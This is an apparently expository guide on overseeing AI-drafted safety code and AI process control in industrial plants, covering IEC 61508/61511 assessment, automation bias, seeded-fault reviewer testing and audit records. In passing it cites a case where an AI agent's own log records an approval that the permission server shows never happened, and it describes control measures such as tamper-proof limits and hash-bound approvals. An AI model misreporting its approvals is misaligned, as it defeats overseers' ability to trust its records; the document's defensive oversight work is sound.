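If the AI drafted part of a safety system, IEC 61511 also requires an independent functional safety assessment. This is separate from an audit, which checks whether people followed the required procedures. The assessment has five stages: after the hazard analysis and safety requirements, after design, after installation and validation, after a period of operation, and after a modification or before the system is permanently removed from service. According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, the third stage is the minimum requirement and must take place before start-up, or "before the hazards are introduced". On a plant that is already running, the hazards are already present, so the assessor needs to finish before the plant relies on the changed function. This normally means doing the assessment during a shutdown or with other protection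 in place.

The higher the safety integrity level (SIL), the more independent the assessor must be. The SIL expresses how much the safety function must reduce a risk. SIL 1 means a reduction by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, up to 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4. ABB refers companies to clause 8 of the first part of IEC 61508 for the rules on who may assess. SIL 1 requires at least an independent person, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or an outside organisation, and SIL 4 an outside organisation. Where there is a choice, new technology and lack of experience are reasons to take the stricter option, and at most plants AI-drafted safety code involves both.

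Keswick (2019), in *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences*, found that conformity is harder to demonstrate for existing safety systems that need modification than for new ones. An AI assistant makes such modifications easy to propose, so assessors could face more of these difficult cases.

### Why a code generator needs the strictest treatment

IEC 61508 also sorts engineers' software tools into three classes, according to how an error in the tool could affect the safety program. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the executable program. A T2 tool tests or checks the program, so a faulty one may miss an error but can't insert one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the executable program, so its errors may end up there too. Engineers must assess how far they rely on T2 and T3 tools and how those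 tools could fail. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence from validation and a history of successful use that it conforms to its specification. Without that evidence, they need measures to control the faults it may introduce.

A language model that drafts safety code belongs in T3 as soon as somebody pastes its output into the project. Having an engineer read every line first doesn't change this if the program contains lines she wouldn't have thought of. The model is only an elaborate text editor if she designed the logic herself and used the model to type it.

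The usual evidence for a T3 tool is hard to produce for a language model. No specification determines the correct code for every prompt, the same prompt can yield different code, and a history of success loses much of its value when the supplier replaces the model. The remaining option is to check the output in full, as if an unknown contractor had written it. A certificate for the PLC vendor's software doesn't remove this need. Rockwell Automation's *Application Development and Testing* says that its programming software is certified under the standard's clause on tools, but it also tells users to assess the suitability of any other tool that generates logic for import and to verify everything they download.

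Marszal of Kenexis predicts that language models will write safety code, but not everyone agrees. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) gives a quick "no" to whether such code can satisfy IEC 61508. He points to more than 50 documentation requirements and says nobody would believe a model's claim to have met them. This is a good argument against relying on the model's own paperwork. It is less persuasive if people write the specification, verify the code and produce the documents themselves, but then the AI may not save them much time.

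CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, generates safety code without a language model. Germinario, Fernández and Blanco describe the method in *Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards*. It starts from a cause-and-effect matrix, in which each row is a cause, usually a sensor signal, and each column is an effect, such as closing a valve. A mark in a cell means that the cause triggers the effect, and other entries can require several causes at once or a cause that lasts a set time. A conventional program translates the matrix into ladder logic, a PLC language that looks like an electrical circuit diagram. The team tried the method on the safety system of a test facility for superconducting magnets, with 19 matrices and more than 350 variables.

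CERN's generator always produces the same program from the same matrix, so tests of the generator remain informative until someone changes it. The team decided that certifying it would cost too much. Instead, engineers check each program using formal properties and test cases that the tool also produces from the matrix. These checks can catch errors in translating the matrix into a program, but not errors in the matrix itself. If someone entered 200 seconds instead of 20, the program, properties and tests would all use 200.

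A matrix suits logic that depends on the present state of the inputs, but is much less useful for a long start-up sequence. Where a matrix fits, a plant could let a language model propose it, have an engineer approve every cell and leave the coding to a conventional generator. The model then doesn't have to draw safety logic directly. IEC 61511 favours restricted languages such as ladder logic and function block diagrams, and *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models* reports that models remain more error-prone with function block diagrams. Several of the error rates above come from Structured Text, so they may be too low for safety work.

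### When nobody can review the output first

None of these gates can check the individual commands of an AI system that adjusts the chlorine dose every few seconds. Instead, the person responsible approves in advance the limits within which the system may act, the fallback that takes over if it fails, and the conditions that stop it.

The limits belong in ordinary controller code that the AI cannot alter. Suppose the process engineer allows doses between 0.8 and 1.6 milligrams per litre, and a change of at most 0.1 every ten minutes. From a normal dose of 1.2, a faulty AI would need 40 minutes to reach the upper limit, which gives an operator time to notice. The engineer must still be willing to accept a dose of 0.8 or 1.6 for hours, because the AI may stay at either limit. Values that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. For example, a dose of 0.8 may be enough in warm, clear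 water but too little in cold water after a storm.

Mathematical proof can sometimes cover all the combinations. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes how researchers had a language model write control rules as readable code, then checked them with Z3, an automatic theorem prover. Z3 proved that the best rule had three safety properties, including that it would not overshoot, for all inputs within stated ranges. The researchers tested the remaining properties with random inputs. The proof applies only to the kinds of arithmetic and program flow that the researchers' translation of the code for Z3 supports, and it would be hard to repeat for a large neural network. It also assumes that sensor readings are accurate, so it does not cover a sensor that reads 20 per cent low.

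The fallback needs to be designed as carefully as the AI. The simplest fallback holds the pump at its last speed, which can be dangerous. If the pump was delivering 600 grams an hour into a flow of 500 cubic metres of water an hour and the flow then halves, the dose doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 milligrams per litre, well above the limit that the engineer set for the AI. A fallback that calculates the pump speed from the flow avoids this.

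Stop conditions might include two chlorine sensors that disagree, water outside the range in which the plant tested the AI, or no signal from the AI for 30 seconds. The plant should test each condition, for example by pulling out the network cable and timing the switch to the fallback. It should also decide who may turn the AI back on, since an automatic restart could repeat the fault all night.

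Before approving this setup, the engineer can run the AI for some weeks without connecting it to the pump and compare its commands with what the operators did. Once it is connected, the most useful evidence is the log of its commands, including every command that the limits restricted. If the AI is at its upper limit for a third of the week, someone has to find out whether the limit or the AI is wrong. Retraining the model requires a new approval, even if the limits stay the same.

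### Harm to a running plant

The research establishes no case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI-assisted change harmed a live industrial operation. Kim and colleagues and Chen and colleagues ran their programs in software, so their results show how often drafts are wrong, not how often those errors harm a plant. Tu and colleagues report industrial use, with an average cut of 45 per cent in PLC development time across several internal projects, but that figure does not measure whether the changes caused harm.

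This is weak reassurance, because an accident investigation could easily miss the AI's part. A program in a controller carries no reliable sign of who or what drafted it. If the change request reads "pump logic updated", the investigator will find a timer that was too short and record a programming error. A convincing report would need the exact version running at the time, proof that an AI system had drafted the faulty part, and a reason to rule out other causes such as a failed sensor. A plant can make its own cases traceable by stating on every change request whether AI drafted any of the change, and by including the same question on its incident form.

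## Measuring whether reviewers catch faults

A qualified reviewer can still miss a fault in an AI's draft because she is tired or the change is very long. Automation bias may also lead her to follow wrong advice from a machine, either because she overlooks signs of an error or because she assumes the machine's judgement is better than hers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

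Trusting an AI assistant is often reasonable at first. If its last thirty drafts were sound, a reviewer who barely reads the next one probably won't miss a fault. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A plant that tries out its AI assistant on the easiest jobs first also shows reviewers its strengths before its weaknesses.

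### Experiments on automation bias

Some of the largest measured effects come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

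| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. Experience helped, but even this group gave the wrong grade more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI. The figures apply even less directly to a plant, where a code reviewer can run a doubtful program in a simulator.

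An AI system can also mislead reviewers by missing a fault. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study in which ten readers examined 60 cases, first unaided and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye-tracking showed they also looked at those cases less. The plant equivalent is an AI code checker that reports "no issues found" on faulty code. The same readers became better at clearing healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, so an AI tool's misses may be more dangerous than its false alarms.

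Other studies found weaker effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a clear automation bias rate of about 7 per cent among pathologists, whose performance generally improved with AI. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker where experts did realistic tasks, and many of the studies that found bias had used online workers with no stake in the outcome. A plant's reviewers are experts doing their own job, so they may well do better than the mammography figures suggest.

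The experiment closest to PLC review involved ordinary software. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) hid 48 faults in 12 short programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers who worked without AI found a median of half the faults, and so did those who started from a ChatGPT review. ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42 per cent of the faults on average, so the developers who started from them had added very little. These developers concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had mentioned, and together commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers without AI.

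A plant should not expect its own reviewers to catch half the faults. The programs were in Python or Java, and most of the hidden faults made the code harder to maintain without making it behave incorrectly. The narrowing of reviewers' attention is more likely to occur in plants too, because it doesn't depend on the programming language. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted her own comments, which would be easy for a plant to adopt.

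*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for visual inspection on the factory floor. Workers at a Siemens factory judged images of circuit boards, with about ten seconds for each. All of them saw an AI quality score, and some also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. Those with heatmaps performed 7.7 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). This benefit should carry over well to an operator who can compare a highlighted sensor trend with the process. Highlighting is less promising for code, because it draws attention away from cases the AI omitted.

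How a plant organises review also matters. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online participants to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. This supports the earlier advice against making it more work to refuse than to approve, although the participants were not engineers and nobody's safety depended on their answers.

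### Review load

AI can produce drafts faster than a plant can train reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

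The company reached its target after ten months. By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

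The share of changes that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that both measures miss defects and incidents. This result also carries over least well to a plant, because a software company can often reverse a bad change before it does much damage, while plant staff may discover a bad interlock only when somebody gets hurt.

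The company coped partly by letting more changes through without human review. A plant with a mandatory review step can't do that openly, so the pressure would probably lead to shorter reviews that look the same in the records. Counting every review comment, including those from AI agents, would hide the problem further. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

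Suppose a refinery releases 600 AI-drafted changes a year and sets aside 80 reviewer-hours for them. That is 4,800 minutes, or 8 minutes for each change. ABB's researchers estimated a median of 43 minutes for checking one plant section. At that rate, 80 hours would cover only 111 changes. Most changes are probably much smaller than a plant section, though. If 500 of them take 3 minutes each, the other 100 can have 33 minutes each, which may be enough.

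The file should record the time spent on each review alongside the size of the change, because the average review time is little use on its own. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on 300 lines of code can't have traced them, though a long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer was paying attention.

### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of testing oversight. An auditor using a checklist confirms, for example, that the overseer has been adequately trained and told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the AI for a set period while testers measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the outputs that should be overridden.

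Checklists are inexpensive, familiar to auditors and easy to repeat, and auditors can reliably use them to find things that are missing altogether. But a plant can tick every item even if its reviewers don't catch any faults. Langer and colleagues add that the list of possible items is endless, and that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

An empirical test provides evidence of whether oversight works, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another task. It is unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues also point out that some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed correct answer to test against. This is less of a problem in a plant, where engineers can usually agree on whether the standby chlorine pump should have started.

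Langer and colleagues suggest, as one option, using a checklist first and adding an empirical test if the result is unclear. In a plant, the electrical engineer with long service and a course certificate would get a clear checklist result, so nobody would test her and discover that she misses timing faults. It is safer to test empirically wherever a missed fault could injure someone, however good the checklist result.

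Soares (2026) describes testing reviewers with known errors as a proposal, not a current regulatory requirement. The source, *Oversight is only as strong as the evidence behind it*, is a blog post for a company that sells AI writing tools to the life sciences industry. An auditor can't demand such a test unless a contract or the plant's own procedure requires it. A medicines company that follows draft Annex 22 could use such a test to monitor its operators' performance, but the draft doesn't prescribe it.

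### Running a seeded-fault test

A seeded fault is a known error placed in review material, outside live operation, to test whether reviewers find it. The plant needs a custodian to run the test, and the custodian should be a competent engineer who is not one of the reviewers.

The test faults should be realistic, and the best source is the plant's own collection of wrong AI outputs. The custodian at the water works might shorten a timer, remove the branch that handles a failed flow sensor, or correct the block for pump A but not the copy for pump B. Each faulty program should compile and pass the automated checks, since a reviewer would not normally see one that didn't. The custodian runs each program in a simulator to confirm that the fault causes wrong behaviour, and writes down what a reviewer would have to notice. The test must also include changes without faults, or a reviewer could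 score 100 per cent by rejecting everything.

Seeded faults become real faults if they reach a controller, so the custodian should put the drafts containing them in a copy of the review system that has no connection to any controller, under accounts that cannot download. The download tool on the real system should also block those exact files. After the test, the custodian should delete every seeded file, checking each one off a list.

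Operators have to be tested in a simulator instead. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) offers a design to copy. Four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant with different levels of support, including AI advice for one group. A plant could compare how its own operators handle the same process upsets with and without AI advice.

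Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which drafts contain faults or how many do. They also need the same time, screens and tools as in normal work. A reviewer who usually gets 8 minutes should get 8 minutes in the test, even if that proves too short. To measure automation bias, the custodian can attach the AI's usual "all checks passed" note to half the drafts and compare the share of faults caught in each half.

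Auditors should score both misses and false alarms. Suppose a reviewer receives 40 faulty changes and 60 sound ones. She identifies the fault in 34 of the faulty changes and wrongly refuses 3 of the sound ones, so her detection rate is 85 per cent (34 ÷ 40) and her false-alarm rate is 5 per cent (3 ÷ 60). A refusal counts as a detection only if her reason describes the fault. If the fault is a timer set too short and she refuses the change because of a misspelt comment, she has missed it. "Could not check" should be recorded separately, because it doesn't show that she saw anything wrong.

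Reviewers who raise too many false alarms lose their colleagues' attention. False alarms may also be more common than misses. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from both the US Military Academy and the general public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

The list of faults a reviewer missed is more useful than her score. If five of the six missed faults involved timing, she needs practice with timing or a simulation that covers it. The retest needs different programs with new faults, because she will remember the old ones. She also needs a retest when the model or drafting mode changes.

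### How much a score proves

A score of 34 out of 40 is an estimate of the reviewer's true detection rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 70 to 94 per cent. If the plant's procedure requires 90 per cent, this test does not show whether she meets it. Adding faults to the test narrows the range slowly. A score of 17 out of 20 would give a range of about 62 to 97 per cent, and 170 out of 200 would give about 79 to 90 per cent.

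A plant may want to claim that a reviewer catches at least 95 per cent of faults, with 95 per cent confidence. The smallest test that can support this claim has 59 faults and no misses. A reviewer who catches exactly 95 per cent has a 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 chance of catching two in a row, and a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n in a row. The test has to be long enough for that chance to be no more than 5 per cent. It is 5.1 per cent after 58 faults and 4.8 per cent after 59. For a required detection rate p and confidence C, the general formula is:

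n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(p)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that reviewers catch at least 90 per cent of faults, a plant must test them on 29 faults with no misses. A claim of 99 per cent requires 299 faults with no misses. A claim of 95 per cent that allows one miss requires 93 faults, and the plant must decide to allow the miss before the test starts.

A reviewer who catches 98 per cent of faults would pass the 59-fault test, which allows no misses, only about 30 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁹). Failing is therefore poor evidence that her catch rate is below 95 per cent, and the plant should calculate a confidence interval for that rate before it withdraws her authorisation.

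The formula also assumes that each fault is an independent trial. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested AI code reviewers on planted defects and found no errors in 178 of their claims. The usual calculation would put the error rate below about 2.1 per cent, but Kwon declines to state that as a limit because the claims were not independent. If the water works puts 59 faults into six programs and the reviewer misunderstands one program, that one misunderstanding may cause her to miss ten faults. Spreading the faults over more programs reduces this problem.

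Combining several reviewers' results can hide a weak reviewer. If three reviewers each find 10 out of 10 faults and a fourth finds 4 out of 10, the combined result is 34 out of 40.

### Reading the approval log

The plant can compare the test result with its approval log. If 2 per cent of the refinery's 600 changes are faulty and its reviewers catch 85 per cent of faults, as they did in the test, they should correctly refuse about 600 × 0.02 × 0.85 = 10.2 changes in the year. If both figures are right, the chance of no correct refusals is about 1 in 30,000, so a log with no refusals needs an explanation.

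| | Faulty changes | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and reviewers as expected | 12 | 10.2 | 1.8 |
| Much better AI (0.1% faulty), same reviewers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Same AI, reviewers sign without reading | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The cases in the second and third rows could easily produce the same log with no refusals. The log alone doesn't show whether the AI was better or the review was worse, although the refinery is much safer in one case than in the other. The difference would show up later, when simulation, site tests or operation reveal faults in approved changes. A second engineer could also re-review some approved changes without seeing the first decision. Before making either check, the plant should count the objections that reviewers settled by phone.

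Ten refusals would not prove that the reviewers are working well either. If they wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the 588 sound changes, they add about 29 false refusals, and only a quarter of all refusals are correct. Even if the log contains exactly ten refusals, all ten might be objections to layout. Reviewers therefore need to give reasons for refusal that are specific enough for somebody to classify.

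### What a second check adds

If two reviewers each catch 85 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, together they would catch 97.75 per cent. The first misses 15 per cent, and the second misses 15 per cent of those, which leaves 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 per cent. Of the refinery's 12 faulty changes, on average 1.8 would get past one reviewer and 0.27 would get past both.

Two reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that neither can see one fault in ten, such as a delay that depends on an undocumented length of pipe. If each catches 85 per cent of all faults, each must catch about 94.4 per cent of the visible ones. Together they catch 99.7 per cent of the visible faults but about 90 per cent of all faults, so 1.2 of the 12 faulty changes get through. The second reviewer catches about a third of the faults the first missed, instead of the 85 per cent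 expected if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

AI reviewers can miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests in which a model checked code from its own model family. One program used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. In all five runs the reviewer raised an objection about sorting instead and rated the program correct. In a further test with reviewers from several families, detection still ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the subject and the model. Buying the reviewer from a different supplier may not help if neither model has information about how the plant works.

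A human and an AI reviewer seem to differ more than two AI reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI and 3.4 per cent for two humans. Reviewers of a paper can choose from many valid criticisms, so these figures don't measure how often two reviewers would miss the same dangerous fault.

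A plant can measure whether two checks miss the same faults by giving both the same 40 seeded faults. If each misses six and their misses are independent, they should have about one missed fault in common (40 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.9). If they have five in common, the second check has caught only one fault that the first missed. A simulation that finds only 60 per cent of faults may be more useful than a second reviewer if it finds the timing faults that the first reviewer misses.

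### Gaming and rare faults

People who know that a test matters may find ways to pass it without reviewing any better. Reviewers may tell each other the answers, or notice that drafts with planted faults always arrive on a Friday from the same account. A manager could choose easy faults or have only the best reviewer take the test.

Repeating the test until somebody passes is harder to spot. A reviewer who catches exactly 95 per cent of faults has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 59-fault test once, but a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts. The plant must keep the results of every test, including those it stopped early.

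Even an honest test will probably overestimate everyday performance, because people search harder when they expect to find something. In the example, 40 of 100 test drafts contained a fault, compared with 2 of 100 in real work. Breast screening researchers face the same problem. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases to study how a high share of cancers affects radiologists.

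A plant can make the test more realistic by mixing a few seeded drafts into the normal review queue each month. This is riskier than testing in a separate system, because an approved draft could move towards release. It is only acceptable if every approved draft first goes to a holding area that can't send anything to a controller, and the custodian removes the seeded drafts there. A plant that can't guarantee this should use the separate system and treat the score as optimistic.

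Some dangerous faults are so rare that no reviewer at the plant has ever seen one. Seeding such faults is almost the only way to find out whether reviewers would notice them, but somebody has to think of the faults first, and the plant's hazard analysis is a good place to look for them. A high score on common faults is no evidence that reviewers would catch a type the test didn't include.

### When staff object

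Reviewers may see the test as a trap or a way to collect evidence against them. That concern is justified if the plant gives them 8 minutes for a 40-minute job and then disciplines them for the faults they miss. The plant should agree the rules with staff or their representatives beforehand, including who sees individual results and what happens after a poor one. A reviewer who misses most timing faults should not approve timing changes alone, so the plant can't promise that a poor result will have no consequences, but it can promise to look first at the time, tools and training the reviewer had.

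In their workshops on AI grading, Faas and colleagues found that participants often checked every test and considered this both ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew about the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for its mistakes. Sharing the seeded faults and the reasoning behind them after each seeded-fault exercise would give reviewers more of that knowledge, provided the custodian then retires those faults.

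Paying people for good scores is unlikely to solve the problem, since Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from bonuses. They did find that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but choosing sceptics by questionnaire may not be an adequate substitute for the test, because people who say they distrust AI may not review its work more thoroughly. Most of the 239 software practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported less initial trust in AI-authored changes than in human-authored ones, yet the range of checks they described was much the same for both.

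The most practical objection is the time testing takes. At 8 minutes each, 100 test drafts take one reviewer more than 13 hours, a sixth of the refinery's yearly review budget. A small plant can start with ten faults mixed with some sound changes. A reviewer who finds all ten can be said, with 95 per cent confidence, to catch only at least about 74 per cent of faults, but one who misses half of all faults would find all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

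## Assembling the evidence file

The evidence file is the linked set of records that supports the claim that a competent, authorised person checked a change before release. An auditor needs it because a reviewer's score on test drafts doesn't show what she did with the program that a controller is running today. The core of the file is one record for each review. The plant has to capture most of that record on the day of the review, because some of the facts can't be recovered a week later.

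### What one review record holds

| Field | What an auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Change number | Which request the draft answers, and whether another reviewer has already refused it |
| AI system, version and mode | Whether the reviewer was authorised for this tool; which other programs need checking if the version proves faulty |
| Instructions and inputs | Whether a fault began with the tool or with the request |
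| Output as the AI delivered it | Which lines the AI wrote and which a person changed |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the fault was visible to her |
| Checks and results | Which faults the review could have found |
| Decision and reason | Whether she judged this change or only signed it |
| Identity and authority at that moment | Who signed, and whether that person could have refused |
| Times | Whether the review came before release, and how long it took |
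| Fingerprint (hash) of the released program | Whether the controller runs the program she approved |

What the reviewer saw is the hardest of these to recover later. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, Royce Priem argues that what a person saw, and whether they could still intervene, exist only at the moment of decision. This is a personal opinion, but a plant can easily confirm it. An AI summary reading "no functional changes" at the top of the screen may explain why a reviewer missed a deleted line, but the next software update may remove that summary from the display. The review system should therefore save the comparison of versions, the AI's summary and any warnings as the reviewer saw them.

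The entry for checks needs to give the condition tested, the expected result and the actual one. "Tested, OK" doesn't show whether the check could have revealed a fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw an AI coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would reveal a fault.

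To show authority, the record should hold a copy of the reviewer's authorisation as it stood at the time of the decision. A link to the current register would only show an auditor who is authorised at the time of the audit. Signed receipts in *CATP* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, similarly contain details copied from the policy in force at the time of the decision, never from the current policy file.

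A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that people approve the hash of an exact instruction, so that their approval never carries over to a different instruction. Under that rule, the download tool at the water works could have blocked the program whose timer changed after the review.

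Hashing a PLC program takes some care because the controller runs a compiled file, and compiling the same source twice can give different files if the compiler inserts the time of compilation. Some controllers also store set points with the program, so an operator's ordinary adjustment would change the hash. The plant should hash the compiled file before downloading it, excluding values that operators may adjust, then read the program back from the controller and compare the hashes. If the controller can't return the program in that form, its built-in checksum is the next best option.

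*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) derives ten questions from what a later reader must be able to do with a decision: explain it, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Most of the answers belong in the fields above, but three need their own entries: what the approval does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, and where to send an objection. For example, approval of a dosing program might exclude flows above 600 cubic metres an hour and lapse when the plant fits a different pump. If the file omits those limits, an engineer may later read "approved" as "safe in all conditions".

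### Logs and audit records

A raw log is a list of events that a computer records automatically as they happen. CISA advises plants to log an AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps. The review system's log might show that an engineer's account opened a draft at 13:15 and approved it at 14:20, but not which requirement she checked it against or why she was satisfied. An audit record brings together everything relevant to one decision, so that somebody who wasn't there can follow it.

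*Brain API* (2026) compares a decision record with an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests in a system that governs AI agents. The researchers took six questions that an auditor might ask and tried to answer them from each record alone. They could answer all six from the decision record and two from the log. The gap would probably be smaller in a fairer comparison, because the researchers built the system and chose the questions themselves, and two of the questions concerned alternatives that the simpler checker behind the log never receives.

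Many events need only a log entry. Brandes argues that there is a decision to record only when something was unsettled. For example, a log entry is enough when an AI system raises a chlorine dose from 1.20 to 1.25 milligrams per litre within approved limits, because the process engineer made the judgement when she set those limits.

Refusals, by contrast, need full records because they are some of a plant's best evidence of authority. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling AI agents, calls for signed receipts for denied and deferred actions as well as permitted ones.

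The audit record cannot replace the log, because the department under audit writes the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The auditor compares three logs, one written by the agent, one by the server that issues permissions and one by the mail gateway. For one email, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the permission server's log is complete and contains no approval, so the firm's claim is false.

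The plant's equivalents are the review system, the register of authorised reviewers and the controller's download log. Somebody should match reviews and downloads in both directions. A download without a review record is a serious gap, but a missing download may simply mean that the reviewer refused the change.

### Signatures and tamper evidence

Medicine makers have some of the most detailed rules on electronic signatures. The 2025 draft of *Annex 11*, from the EU and PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, would require people to authenticate again each time they sign. The signature would display the person's full name, the time and the meaning, such as "reviewer" or "approver". If anyone altered the record afterwards, it would have to appear as unsigned.

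For ink signatures on electronic records, the draft suggests printing the file's hash on the signature page, which a small factory could start doing immediately. The draft would not accept a smart card as the only proof of identity at signing, so the physical token that keeps an AI agent from approving its own work should be used with a password.

The consultation closed in October 2025, and slides from the Irish medicines regulator, HPRA (2026), still list the text as a draft in May. In the US, 21 CFR Part 11 sets similar requirements for medicines, but only where another rule already requires a signature, according to the practitioner's blog post *The Risk-Based Electronic Signature Decision Framework*. A factory outside the medicines industry can borrow these ideas without requiring a formal signature for every click.

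A plant can make tampering visible by keeping its log as a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain from that point, so the plant should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as an insurer.

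Zhao distinguishes this integrity from completeness. An unbroken chain is good evidence that nobody altered the entries, but not that every event was recorded. CATP likewise acknowledges that a signed receipt can't prove that the computer that issued it was trustworthy.

### How long to keep the file

Legal retention periods differ by record, from six months for some AI logs to five years for some machine software, and they start on different dates. The simplest method is to work out when each legal and contractual duty ends and keep the whole file until the latest of those dates. If records are deleted on separate schedules, the index may outlast the logs it points to. If the program is still running after the latest date, people may still need to know who approved it, so the plant should keep the file at least until it replaces the program.

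Personal data is an exception, since EU law doesn't allow employers to keep it longer than they need it. The file needs the reviewer's authorisation and the assessment behind it, but not her annual appraisal.

The draft Annex 11 would have companies protect archived records from changes, keep the audit trail with them, and verify files, for example by checksum, before deleting the originals. Users should also be able to search and sort the archive. A plant also needs to keep the old programming software, or nobody will be able to open the archived project.

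A supplier that hosts an AI model may delete prompts after a few weeks and later retire the model, so the plant should export the prompt and output the same day. Brandes wants the record to show whether anyone can repeat the decision. For example, the plant might record that the simulation can be repeated but the AI draft cannot.

### From records to an argument

Even when the records are good, an auditor has to work out why they should be convincing unless the file includes an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim holds in a stated setting. Engineers use assurance cases for complex systems such as aircraft.

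*Annexe 5* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists several notations, including Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments and Evidence. The reference text for GSN is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In a GSN diagram, a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram explains how smaller claims add up to it, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. Arrows run from each claim to its support. For a file of this size, a table serves the same purpose and more people at the plant can read it.

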